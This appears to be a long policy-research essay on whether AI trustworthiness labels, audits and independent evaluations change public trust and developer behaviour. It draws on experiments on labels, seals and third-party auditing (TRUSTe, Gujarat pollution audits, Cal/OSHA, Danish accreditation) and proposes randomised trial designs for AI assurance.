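Trust in a product can change without changing trust in its maker. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 adults in Germany and Austria pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products had a traffic-light label indicating low, intermediate or high trustworthiness, and others had no label. Trust in the product rose with the level on the label, but ratings of the brand did not. The brands were invented, and participants saw each with only one product, so the result may not apply to a company as familiar as OpenAI.

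Trust in the evaluator matters because most people can't judge the AI for themselves. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) describe certifiers as "trust surrogates", institutions that people trust in place of the system. They asked 302 Swiss adults who should award a label for AI. About 49% of the answers named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and 5% a company.

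People who work with AI may insist less on independent certification. For *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 practitioners about labels that summarise a model's performance and energy use. The credibility of the labelling body strongly influenced the practitioners' trust, but they disagreed about whether developers could certify themselves.

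### Why more trust is the wrong goal

Trust is calibrated when people trust sound systems more than unsound ones. One simple measure is discrimination, the average trust in sound systems minus the average trust in unsound ones.

Suppose people rate their trust in AI systems from 0 to 100, and at first give every system a 50 because they can't tell which are sound. Then either a certifier puts the same label on all of them, or an evaluator publishes honest reports on each.

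| | Trust in sound systems | Trust in unsound systems | Average trust | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Same label on every system | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Honest reports | 60 | 40 | 50 | 20 |

The reports have helped people tell sound systems from unsound ones, while the label has only made people more willing to rely on unsound ones. A poll of average trust would hide this difference, showing a 10-point gain from the label and none from the reports.

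The averages assume equal numbers of sound and unsound systems. If 80% were sound, honest reports would raise average trust to 56, and if 20% were sound, they would lower it to 44. Discrimination would be 20 in both cases. But discrimination is an incomplete measure, because it would also be 20 if people rated sound systems at 25 and unsound ones at 5, and they would then be avoiding systems that could serve them well.

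Evaluators also make mistakes, which weakens the effect of their reports. If people respond only to the report, then

discrimination = (trust after a good report − trust after a bad report) × (share of sound systems that get a good report − share of unsound systems that do)

If an evaluator correctly judges 80% of sound systems and 80% of unsound ones, discrimination falls from 20 to 20 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 12. A survey can measure only the first factor (20), because it shows how people respond to reports, not whether the reports are right.

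Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a randomised experiment with 4,927 US adults. Adding reference links to an AI-written answer increased trust in it by the same amount whether the links were valid or the AI had made them up. An audit seal could easily raise trust in good and bad systems alike if few people look at the report behind it.

Pfeuffer's traffic-light labels showed bad ratings as well as good ones. Participants trusted products with a high rating more than those with a low one, and they trusted unlabelled products about as much as those with an intermediate rating. People who scored higher on a test of AI literacy reacted more strongly to both high and low ratings. An ordinary certificate gives much less information, since a product without one might have failed an audit or never been audited.

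### Experiments with labels and certificates

Scharowski and colleagues asked each participant to choose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). Participants rated their trust in both. They then learned about an existing Swiss label for digital services, which requires an audit against 35 criteria, and rated both again, assuming each had the label.

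Trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 points out of 100 for the high-stakes system, and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes one. Willingness to use the systems rose by 8.4 and 4.6 points respectively. The foundation behind the label paid for part of the sample, although Scharowski and colleagues say they designed and analysed the study independently.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains in three randomised experiments. Participants read about invented systems such as MyJob, which decides whether applicants get a job interview. Only some participants saw a label for "trustworthy AI", which raised both trust and the stated intention to use the system. In the second experiment, a label that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised trust more than a plain one.

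The third experiment, with 846 people sampled to resemble the UK population, also tested whether a label on one system affects trust in another. People who had seen a labelled system rated an unlabelled one 0.3 points lower for competence, on a seven-point scale, than people who had seen no labels. The lower rating would be useful if the unlabelled system had failed an audit, but unfair if the system was sound and its developer could not afford an audit.

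A 2025 experiment on financial advice found no gain. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest some of it. They randomly assigned each person to one of four advisers:

- an AI with no information about quality checks
- an AI certified by TÜV, a well-known German inspection body
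- an AI that had passed formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every possible input
- a certified human.

On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.16 for the unchecked AI adviser, 3.06 for the certified one and 3.04 for the verified one. These differences could easily be due to chance. The checks did make people feel they better understood how the adviser worked, which is different from trusting it.

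The table shows trust ratings converted to a 100-point scale, which makes the disagreement between the experiments easier to see. For the experiments by de Almeida and colleagues, it uses ratings of the system's competence.

| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues, high stakes | 302 | The same people before they saw the label | +9 |
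| Scharowski and colleagues, low stakes | 302 | The same people before they saw the label | +7 |
| De Almeida and colleagues, first experiment | 128 | No label | +16 |
| De Almeida and colleagues, second experiment, detailed label | 232 across three groups | No label | +44 |
| De Almeida and colleagues, third experiment | 846 | A notice that the system had no label | +13 |
| Tausch and colleagues, certified AI | 520 across four groups | No information about checks | −2.5 |
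| Tausch and colleagues, verified AI | 520 across four groups | No information about checks | −3 |

The 44-point gain is hard to believe as an estimate for the general public. The study recruited its participants through social media and direct messages, and the same team found a gain less than a third as large with a more representative sample.

A rough 95% interval for the effect of certification on trust in the robo-adviser runs from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 3. A gain of 9 points in that setting is therefore unlikely, and the null result isn't just due to having too few participants.

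Earlier research is also mixed. Tausch and colleagues cite a 2008 study of online shopping by Kim and colleagues, which found that labels had no effect on trust, and a 2016 study by Kim and others, which found that seals increased it. In 2024, Wischnewski (who also worked on the robo-adviser study) and others found that certification labels for AI had no effect.

### Why the results differ

Labels may help only systems that people don't already trust. Wischnewski's team suggested this explanation for its 2024 result, and some of the Swiss figures fit it. With the label, willingness to use AI for hiring rose from 36 to 64 points, while willingness to use it for price comparison rose only from 75 to 80.

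But starting levels can't explain the main disagreement. Without a label, trust stood at about 49 points for the Swiss high-stakes systems, 54 for the systems in the third UK experiment and 54 for the robo-adviser. With a label, it rose by 9 and 13 points for the first two and fell by 2.5 for the robo-adviser.

Differences in design are a better explanation. The Swiss participants rated a system, learned about a label and then rated the same system again. Many must have guessed what the researchers were looking for, and no group rated the system twice without seeing a label. Each participant in the robo-adviser experiment saw only one version. Participants also completed a simulated consultation and looked at a portfolio before they reported their trust, which gave them other things to think about.

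The comparison groups differed too. In the third UK experiment, people in the comparison group read that some AI systems had earned a label for trustworthiness and that this one had not. Part of the 13-point gap could therefore come from people losing trust in the unlabelled system.

The wording may matter most. Participants in the UK experiment read that experts had verified the labelled system against criteria for trustworthy AI, so it is unsurprising that they rated it as more trustworthy. The text about the certified robo-adviser said that TÜV had checked its standards and processes, but added that this "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". That warning may have cancelled out the benefit of the certificate.

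Some labels may increase trust because people think they cover more than they do. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor in which a seal for online shops covered business and security practices, but consumers took it as a sign of product quality. An AI company could benefit from the same mistake if users took an audit of its safety framework as evidence that its model gives accurate answers.

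### Stated trust and behaviour

People don't always act on the trust they report, so researchers can also measure behaviour, such as whether people use a system, whether they accept its answers, and what they will pay for it. Pfeuffer found that people were willing to pay more for products with better labels, but nobody in that study had to spend any money.

Tausch and colleagues measured behaviour by asking people how much of the inheritance they would hand over to the AI. The average was €51,673 for the unchecked AI, €54,454 for the certified one and €56,020 for the verified one. The median was €65,000 for the verified AI and €50,000 for the other two.

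The medians look far apart, but the differences were not statistically significant, and medians can jump when many people choose round numbers. A rough 95% interval for the difference in averages between the verified and unchecked AI runs from −€3,200 to +€11,900. Tausch and colleagues suggest that seals might influence behaviour without people noticing. The experiment provides little evidence of a useful effect on investment, though it can't rule one out.

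It does show that stated trust only partly predicts people's choices, since differences in trust explained about 24% of the variation in how much they invested. That figure may not apply to real investments, because the money was imaginary.

The adviser's results affected participants' trust far more than certificates did. At the end, participants learned that their adviser had either gained 10% or lost 3% a year over five years. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher among those told of a gain than among those told of a loss, although the text attributed the result partly to the market. People who have used a chatbot for months may likewise give their own experience much more weight than an evaluator's report.

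Real behaviour is easier to observe online. A company can show a seal to a random half of its visitors and count how many in each half register or buy. Edelman, whose study of seals is discussed below, cites research finding that merchants with seals on comparison-shopping sites could charge more without losing customers.

Greater trust may also make people less careful. Li and Aral found that people with more trust in AI search clicked more and spent less time evaluating the results. If a certificate had the same effect, it would save users of a sound system time, but it would make users of an unsound one less likely to catch its mistakes.

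### Why a poll can't measure the effect

A poll might ask people whether an independent audit would make them trust AI more. Scharowski and colleagues asked a very similar question about labels. About 71% of participants said they would be more likely to accept an AI's decision if the AI had a label, 14% said they wouldn't and 15% gave no answer. When asked which they would prefer to use, 81% chose an AI with a label.

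These answers show that people like the idea of a label, but not how much a label would change their trust. If the 71% who said yes each gained 1 point of trust and nobody else changed, the average would rise by about 0.7 points. If they each gained 20 points, the poll result would be the same but the average would rise by about 14 points.

The question also requires people to predict their own reactions, which they may do badly. Answering no is hard because it might make a person seem not to care about safety. The question also omits what the audit found, so a sensible person, who would trust a system more after a good report and less after a bad one, could only answer that it depends.

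In survey data that Tausch and colleagues cite, about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisers said that professional designations or certifications were very important when they looked for a financial adviser. Yet in Tausch and colleagues' own experiment on robo-advisers, certification had no detectable effect on trust. The samples and questions differ, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a good reason not to use stated preferences to predict how certification will affect trust.

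A pollster could randomly split a sample in two and ask each half to read a description of an AI system and rate their trust in it. The descriptions would be identical, except that one would include a sentence about an audit and its result. The difference between the two average ratings would estimate the effect of that sentence on trust.

Tracking the public's trust over time wouldn't work either, because few people will hear about any one report. If 5% of the public reads about an evaluation and their trust changes by 10 points, average trust changes by only 0.5 points. With a standard deviation of 30 points, a pollster would need about 56,500 people in each of two polls to detect that change reliably. Even then, the pollster couldn't tell whether the report or other news had caused it.

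### When certified companies are the less trustworthy ones

People can respond sensibly to a certificate and still end up worse off if the wrong companies hold it. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested this with about half a million popular websites. The best-known certifier was TRUSTe, which gave websites a privacy seal to display. To find out which sites were actually trustworthy, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that automatically checked sites for spam, spyware, scams and similar problems. (Edelman sat on its advisory board.)

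| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

A certified site was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as an uncertified one. The pattern remained when Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, to check whether certified sites failed more often simply because they were more complex.

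A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Edelman derives this condition from Bayes' rule, and it is equivalent to the second bracket in the discrimination formula being positive. In the table, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. The bracket was therefore negative, and greater trust in the seal would have made people worse at telling trustworthy sites from untrustworthy ones.

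Edelman argues that the cause is adverse selection, in which the companies with the most to hide are the keenest to get a certificate that is easy to obtain. Suppose a seal costs $8,000 a year, roughly TRUSTe's top price. A famous shop would gain only $5,000 in sales from it, because customers already trust the shop. Two unknown shops, one honest and one dishonest, would each gain $20,000. If the certifier requires little more than a fee and a form, both unknown shops buy the seal and the famous one doesn't. If the certifier also makes sure that members don't send spam, and the dishonest shop earns $30,000 from spam, only the honest unknown shop buys it.

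TRUSTe seems to have required little more of applicants than a fee and a completed form. It relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices, and it had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It also earned its money from the sites it certified, so it would have lost revenue by rejecting them.

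Edelman suggests that people are slow to stop believing such a seal, so reputable early members can give it a good name that worse sites later exploit. TRUSTe's history fits this explanation. None of its 61 members in July 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. These figures are based on how the sites behaved when Edelman studied them, because no one had measured their behaviour in earlier years.

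TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website. Both sides could be right, because certification may have somewhat improved every member's conduct while members were still worse on average than sites that never applied. The two sides also measured different things, since a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules.

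A stricter competitor, BBBOnLine, did better. Only 3 of the 287 sites with its privacy seal (about 1%) were untrustworthy. Chance could explain the difference from other sites, since a random group of that size would include only about 7 on average. BBBOnLine investigated applicants in more detail, but this made it slow, and it eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

Developers that volunteer for embedded assessments are probably more careful than average, so adverse selection isn't inevitable in AI assurance. But a cheap certificate with a vague standard would be much more attractive to companies with something to hide. The White House accord doesn't specify a testing method, so its signatories could choose undemanding auditors, and the public would have little way to tell.

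### A better survey experiment

A survey experiment could test together how who conducts an audit, who pays for it and what it finds affect public trust. Each participant would read about one AI assistant and one audit, with the details chosen at random.

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Auditor | Government institute, nonprofit or commercial firm |
| Payer | The developer, or a fund the developer doesn't control |
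| Finding | No serious problem, or a serious problem that the developer has not fixed |

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. One further group would read nothing about an audit, and another would read only that an audit had taken place. The second of these groups matters because companies often mention outside testing without giving the results. If its trust in the company rises, merely mentioning an audit has increased trust by an amount that the findings might not justify.

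Participants would rate their trust in the assistant, its developer, the auditor and AI in general. They would then take a quiz with the assistant's help and earn money for each correct answer. Half would get an assistant that is right 90% of the time, and the other half would get one that is right 60%. Participants would see reports of no serious problem only with the better assistant, and critical reports only with the worse one. They wouldn't learn their scores until later, so they couldn't judge the assistant by its results.

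The behavioural outcome is the share of the assistant's answers that people accept. Suppose that without a report they accept 70% of the better assistant's answers and 65% of the worse one's. With a report, the figures are 80% and 50%. The additional effect on discrimination is then

(80 − 50) − (70 − 65) = 25 percentage points

Who pays for a report may affect trust more when the findings are favorable, because people have reason to doubt a favorable report that the developer paid for but much less reason to doubt a critical one. For example, trust after a favorable report might be 60 if an independent fund paid and 55 if the developer did, while trust after a critical report might be 40 in both cases. Developer funding would then reduce the gap between favorable and critical reports from 20 points to 15. Researchers who looked only at average trust would find a difference of 2.5 points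 between the two funding sources and might dismiss it.

Detecting that 5-point change in the gap takes a large sample. With a standard deviation of 30 points, about what the Swiss study found for high-stakes systems, the number needed for each combination of payer and finding is

n = 7.85 × 4 × 30² ÷ 5² ≈ 1,130

The four combinations need about 4,520 people, spread evenly across the three kinds of auditor. With 565 in each of the two further groups, the total is 5,650, slightly more than Li and Aral recruited. Asking participants about trust a week beforehand would reduce this number, by about half if those answers had a correlation of 0.7 with the later ones.

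The researchers should also check whether people noticed who audited the assistant, who paid for the audit and what it found. Tausch and colleagues could not tell whether their participants had used the information about certification, which makes their null result harder to interpret. But the main analysis should include everyone, because people who remember the details may differ from those who don't. If the reports are invented, the researchers should tell participants at the end of the study.

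Three months later, the researchers would ask the same people about their trust again and invite them to take another paid quiz, with or without the assistant. If a 10-point effect had shrunk to 2 points by then, it would matter little for most decisions about which AI to use. The researchers could first show half of the returning participants a question that the assistant had got wrong, to test whether a good report makes later mistakes damage trust more. Tausch and colleagues expected certified and verified advisers to lose more trust after a failure, but found no clear evidence that they did.

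Some people won't return for the follow-up, and this could bias the results. If the people who trusted the assistant least after reading a critical report dropped out, the rest of that group would be more trusting on average, and the report's effect would seem to have faded more than it had. The researchers should compare how many people return from each group, and use the earlier answers to check whether those who left had trusted the assistant less.

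## Randomised studies

Researchers can randomise what thousands of survey respondents read about an audit. Testing whether audits change what developers do is harder, because researchers would have to randomise which developers the auditors visit, or when, and only a handful of companies build frontier models. The best examples of such randomisation come from Indian factories, Californian workplaces and Danish medical practices, all far more numerous than frontier developers.

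### What random assignment buys

In the earlier example, the careful developer would have 12 safeguards without a review and 14 with one, and the careless developer would have 5 and 7. Suppose a coin toss, rather than volunteering, now decides which of them the evaluators visit. If they visit the careful developer, the gap between the reviewed and unreviewed developers is 14 − 5 = 9. If they visit the careless one, it is 7 − 12 = −5. Both outcomes are equally likely, so the average gap is 2, which is the true effect of a review.

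Random assignment therefore makes the estimate right on average, even if nobody has measured the confounders, but a single result can still be badly wrong, as 9 and −5 are. Researchers would need more developers, or more similar ones, to get reliably close to 2.

Comparing trends instead of levels is a weaker remedy for selection bias than randomisation. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) gave the example of a voluntary US safety programme that admits only firms with injury rates below their industry's average. If 100 average firms adopt the programme's methods and the methods have no effect, some firms will still have fewer injuries two years later by luck, and only those can join. Members will then have low and falling injury rates that the programme did not cause. An AI certificate that developers receive only after passing an audit would bias comparisons in the same way.

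### Changing who picks and pays the auditor

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. Before the experiment, regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. A factory could buy one for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change this for a random half of 473 plants. The other half went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the 233 treated plants, four things changed over two years:

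- The researchers picked the auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, when untreated plants reported paying about 24,000.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

Both groups had audits, so the experiment compares stronger with weaker assurance and doesn't show what audits achieve compared with none.

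The engineers also remeasured pollution at a sample of untreated plants, which used the ordinary audit system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors overstated the share of readings within the limit by 29 percentage points at untreated plants and by about 5 at treated plants. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once reported more honestly at treated plants, so better auditors can't explain the difference.

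About six months after the last audits, treated plants also polluted less than untreated ones, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance, so a study that measured only compliance would have missed nearly all of the improvement. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

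The pollution result is less secure than the honesty result. A few untreated plants with very high readings account for part of it, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the effect to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the high readings are genuine, because those plants had records of violations.

The experiment also can't show which of the four changes mattered, because every treated plant got all of them. Reported pollution at treated plants jumped just when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing.

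### Adding inspections

The same team ran a second experiment with the regulator at the same time, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018). The experiment doubled the rate of government inspections at a random group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

They attribute the small effect to poor targeting. When the regulator chose where to inspect, it visited half the plants less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits it chose. In simulations, inspections chosen by the regulator cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure comes from a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the small effect.

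If evaluators normally choose AI systems where they suspect problems, a trial that assigns them systems at random will understate what their reviews achieve. A better design would have evaluators first list the systems they most want to examine, then randomly select which of those to review.

Random inspections had larger effects in California, where the state's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, picked some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection between 1996 and 2006. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones the agency had not picked. Inspections cut injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, and the declines seemed to last at least five years. The researchers found no sign of harm to sales, wages or company survival.

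One randomised study of workplace safety inspections used workers' compensation claims to count injuries instead of companies' own injury logs, because inspectors often make companies keep fuller logs. In the late 1980s, very large manufacturing plants more than doubled the injury rates they reported after the federal safety agency fined a few of them for poor record-keeping. A trial of AI assurance would have the same problem if it counted the incidents that developers log themselves.

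Despite its title, the study isn't a true randomised trial. The researchers didn't know the full list of firms from which Cal/OSHA had drawn its sample, so they built the comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion over whether to visit. The US Department of Labor therefore rated the causal evidence as moderate, although the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections. Levine adds that the method can't measure how the threat of inspection affects uninspected workplaces (the anticipation pathway).

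### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat result on auditors' honesty has the clearest lesson for AI. An auditor who can lose a client over an unfavourable report has a reason to be lenient, whether the report concerns wastewater or a model's safeguards. If the signatories of the White House accord each choose and pay their own auditor, their arrangement will be much the same as that of the control group plants in Gujarat.

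The size of the effect probably won't carry over to AI assurance. Many of Gujarat's auditors seem to have skipped measurements, which left a lot to improve. METR already takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, so paying it from a fund would change much less.

Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants for what the auditors found. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off. Duflo and colleagues expected plants to clean up only if an honest report would cost them more than cleaning up. Most AI evaluators can't impose any penalty beyond publicity, so more honest reports might have less effect on developers than on the plants.

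Measurement would also be harder for AI. The engineers in Gujarat could recheck an auditor's reading by sampling the same pipe with the same equipment, usually within a couple of weeks. Two honest AI evaluators might disagree about whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen. Rechecks would work better for jailbreaks, which a second team can try to reproduce.

The researchers in California could count ordinary injuries, which happen every year. The catastrophes that worry AI evaluators are too rare to count, so a trial of AI assurance would have to use substitute measures, such as the number of serious flaws not yet fixed or the time an expert needs to break a safeguard.

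### What a lottery could decide

Even with few developers, researchers could randomise several parts of assurance.

| What the lot decides | Effect it identifies | Chance of spillover | Ethical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which minor releases evaluators review before launch, and which after | What review before launch adds to internal testing | High, because later releases inherit earlier fixes | Major releases stay out of the draw |
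| Which risk areas get outside review | What outsiders add in one area of a company | High, because staff may move to the reviewed area | Areas near a dangerous threshold always get a review |
| The order in which developers join a programme | What joining changes, compared with waiting | Moderate, because rivals copy and waiting developers prepare | A developer with a serious incident goes first |
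| Which evaluator does the work | How evaluators differ, not what review achieves | Low, unless evaluators share methods | Only evaluators competent in the area enter the draw |
| Who pays the evaluator | Whether payment by the developer softens reports | Moderate, because some evaluators will work under both arrangements | A developer that pays gets no veto over findings |

In every design, evaluators must tell the developer about a severe finding at once, regardless of the random assignment. Suppose ten minor releases are assigned to review after launch, and evaluators discover through other work that one of them has a severe flaw. They should review it immediately but keep it in its assigned group for the analysis, because moving such releases between groups would bring back selection bias. This reduces the measured effect only slightly. If early review prevents 3 flaws per release, and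 one in ten of the releases assigned to later review is reviewed early, the trial will show an effect of 2.7.

The first design also lets evaluators count the flaws present at launch in the same way for both groups, because they eventually examine every release. The developer's own staff should finish their tests before they learn which group a release is in, since they may test less carefully if they know outsiders are coming. A sealed list of their findings would help prove that they had finished.

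Brundage and colleagues point to issues that government testers found before launch and developers then fixed. Delaying reviews under this design would let some flaws of that kind reach users, so the draw should include only releases that add no dangerous capability. The main statistical problem is spillover. If the next unreviewed release inherits fixes from a reviewed one, the measured effect will shrink, as it does when developers copy each other.

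Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators cover at least three risk areas: the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on those agents, and the alignment of models. Evaluators can't do everything in the first month, so each developer could draw lots to decide which area evaluators examine first. Researchers would then compare progress in that area with progress in the other two at the same company over the same weeks.

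Randomly assigning evaluators to developers would show whether some evaluators are stricter or more skilled than others. It couldn't show whether assurance works, because every developer would receive it. It would still help regulators decide which evaluators to accredit, since at present they can't distinguish a strict evaluator from one that happened to get the worst models.

The trial of who pays evaluators would come closest to repeating the Gujarat experiment. Under the plan in Tech Policy Press, a common fund would both choose and pay the evaluators. Companies might contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million each in 2025 by the plan's estimate. Researchers would ideally vary who chooses and who pays separately, so they could tell which mattered. They would also need a second team to retest a random share of what the first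 had cleared, to tell whether a report with few findings reflected a lenient evaluator or a sound model.

Researchers could also randomise how much notice developers get before an assessment. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* describes a Danish trial by Ehlers and others in which unannounced visits were no better than announced ones at detecting problems in hospitals. The trial didn't examine whether hospitals behaved better between visits, though encouraging this is the main reason to arrive unannounced.

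### Six developers and twenty assignments

Suppose researchers randomly pick three of the six signatories of the White House accord for outside review, and six months later record the share of known flaws each company has fixed. The reviewed companies have fixed 90%, 80% and 60%, and the others 70%, 50% and 40%. The reviewed companies' average is 23 percentage points higher.

A permutation test measures how often the lottery alone would produce a gap at least that large. If review made no difference to any developer, each would have closed the same share of flaws whichever three the lottery had picked, so researchers can calculate the gap under every possible draw. There are 6! ÷ (3! × 3!) = 20 ways to pick three developers from six. Only the actual draw and the one that picks the developers with 90%, 80% and 70% give a gap of at least 23 points, so the one-sided p-value is 2 ÷ 20 = 0.10.

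The test needs no assumption about how the results are distributed, which is useful with so few developers. But its p-value can't be lower than 1 ÷ 20 = 0.05, however much review improves the three companies. For a two-sided test, which also allows for review doing harm, the minimum is 0.10.

The p-value can reach 0.05 only if the three reviewed developers are the three best. If the ordinary differences between developers follow a bell curve, this will happen only about 26% of the time when review improves results by one standard deviation of those differences, and about 62% of the time when it improves them by two. For comparison, the gain in Gujarat was about a fifth of a standard deviation.

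Other designs allow more assignments.

| Design | Possible assignments | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 developers, 2 reviewed | 6 | 0.17 |
| 6 developers in 3 matched pairs, one of each pair reviewed | 8 | 0.125 |
| 6 developers, 3 reviewed | 20 | 0.05 |
| 6 developers with 2 minor releases each, one of the two reviewed before launch | 64 | 0.016 |
| 6 developers, 2 joining in each of three quarters | 90 | 0.011 |
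| 6 developers, each drawing one of three risk areas to go first | 729 | 0.0014 |

Matching similar developers usually makes a comparison more precise, but with only three pairs the result can't reach conventional statistical significance. A low minimum p-value makes a convincing result possible, but doesn't guarantee that the study will detect anything.

### Randomising within developers

Counting findings instead of companies does not by itself solve the problem of small numbers. Suppose evaluators report 20 flaws at each of the six developers, none of them severe. Researchers want to know whether announcing a public retest, with a date, makes developers fix more flaws within 30 days. If they announce retests for every flaw at three of the developers and none at the other three, they will have 120 findings to analyse, but they will still be comparing only three developers with three others.

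Those findings aren't independent, because a well-run company fixes most of its flaws quickly and a badly run one doesn't. The intra-developer correlation measures this as the share of all the variation in results that comes from differences between developers. If it is 0.2, the study loses precision by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2 = 4.8

The 120 findings carry only as much information as 120 ÷ 4.8 = 25 independent ones. Collecting more from the same six developers would add little. With 200 findings from each, the 1,200 findings would be equivalent to about 29 independent ones, and the limit is 6 ÷ 0.2 = 30, however many are collected.

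The alternative is to draw lots within each developer, so that 10 of its 20 flaws get a public retest and 10 don't. Whatever makes a company fast or slow then affects both halves equally and cancels out. Measured as a share of the total variance in results, the variance of the estimated effect is

whole developers: 2 × (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 20) ÷ 3 = 0.16

within developers: 2 × 0.8 ÷ 60 ≈ 0.027

The second is a sixth of the first. If developers fix about half of all flaws, the two designs compare as follows.

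| | Lots decide for whole developers | Lots decide within developers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent findings that the 120 are worth | 25 | 150 |
| Standard error of the effect on the fix rate | 20 points | 8 points |
| Smallest effect the study would detect 80% of the time | 56 points | 23 points |

The 120 findings can give more precision than 120 independent findings would, because the design removes differences between companies, which would add noise to an independent sample. The figures for whole developers are optimistic, since the usual formula works poorly with six units. The within-developer figures assume that retests help about equally at every company. If retests help a lot at some companies and not at all at others, six companies are still too few to predict the effect at a seventh.

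Greater precision comes with a greater risk of spillover. Suppose a developer would normally fix 10 of its 20 flaws. When evaluators announce retests for half of them, its engineers fix 8 of the 10 with a retest and 4 of the 10 without. The trial shows an effect of 40 percentage points, partly because the engineers shifted work from one half to the other. In total, the developer fixed 12 flaws instead of 10, a gain of only 10 points. Researchers should therefore also compare each developer's total with its earlier record, even though that comparison isn't randomised.

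Spillover can also hide an effect, because if a retest prompts the developer to improve how it handles every flaw, results will improve in both groups and the trial will show little difference. Researchers cannot randomise within a developer for outcomes that involve the whole company, such as how its board treats safety reports, so they have to accept a small sample.

### Would developers agree?

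Probably no AI company would join a randomised trial in which some developers never get an outside review, or have to accept one they didn't want. Companies would have less reason to refuse a trial that randomised only the order of reviews they had already promised.

In 2014 Denmark decided that every general practice would be accredited between 2016 and 2018 through an outside assessment against 16 standards. The accreditation institute wanted to spread the visits evenly over the three years, so it drew lots to set the order. Andersen, Pedersen and colleagues (2017), in *Accreditation in general practice in Denmark*, planned to compare the 604 practices due in 2016 with the 648 due in 2018, leaving out the 2017 group to avoid contamination. They chose outcomes from national registers, such as the number of drugs that doctors prescribe to patients over 65, so that practices couldn't influence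 the data by reporting selectively. Riisgaard, Waldorff and colleagues (2020), in *Does accreditation of general practice promote patient-reported quality of care?*, used the same roll-out to study patients' experiences, which shows that several studies can use the same randomisation.

The Danish design has two weaknesses that an AI version could avoid. Practices learned their date a year ahead, and the organisers expected them to start work on the standards then. The 2018 group would therefore have been preparing during 2017, the year of the comparison, which would make accreditation look less effective. The draw also mostly assigned whole municipalities together, of which Denmark has 98, but the protocol treats each practice as a separate cluster. If practices in the same municipality resemble one another, the 1,252 practices provide less information than the same number of independent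 practices would, for the same reason as the 120 findings.

The signatories of the White House accord have already promised to hire auditors, so the order of their first full reviews could be set by lottery. Skilled evaluators are scarce, so some companies will have to wait anyway, and a lottery is a fair way to decide which. Some developers might resist because they could no longer schedule a review for when it would make them look best.

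Staggered entry also accounts for the kind of events that ruined simple comparisons in 2026. Suppose one pair of developers joins each quarter. Every developer adds 1 safeguard a quarter regardless of review, review adds 2 more in the quarter it happens, and an alarming incident in the second quarter leads every developer to add another 4.

| Safeguards added | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
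|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | **3** | 5 | 1 |
| Second pair | 1 | **7** | 1 |
| Third pair | 1 | 5 | **3** |

Bold marks the quarter in which each pair was reviewed. A before-and-after comparison for the second pair would attribute 6 extra safeguards (7 − 1) to the review. Comparing that pair with the third, which is still waiting for review, gives the correct answer of 2, because the incident affected both pairs. No unreviewed developers remain in the third quarter, so the design can't show whether the effects last for years.

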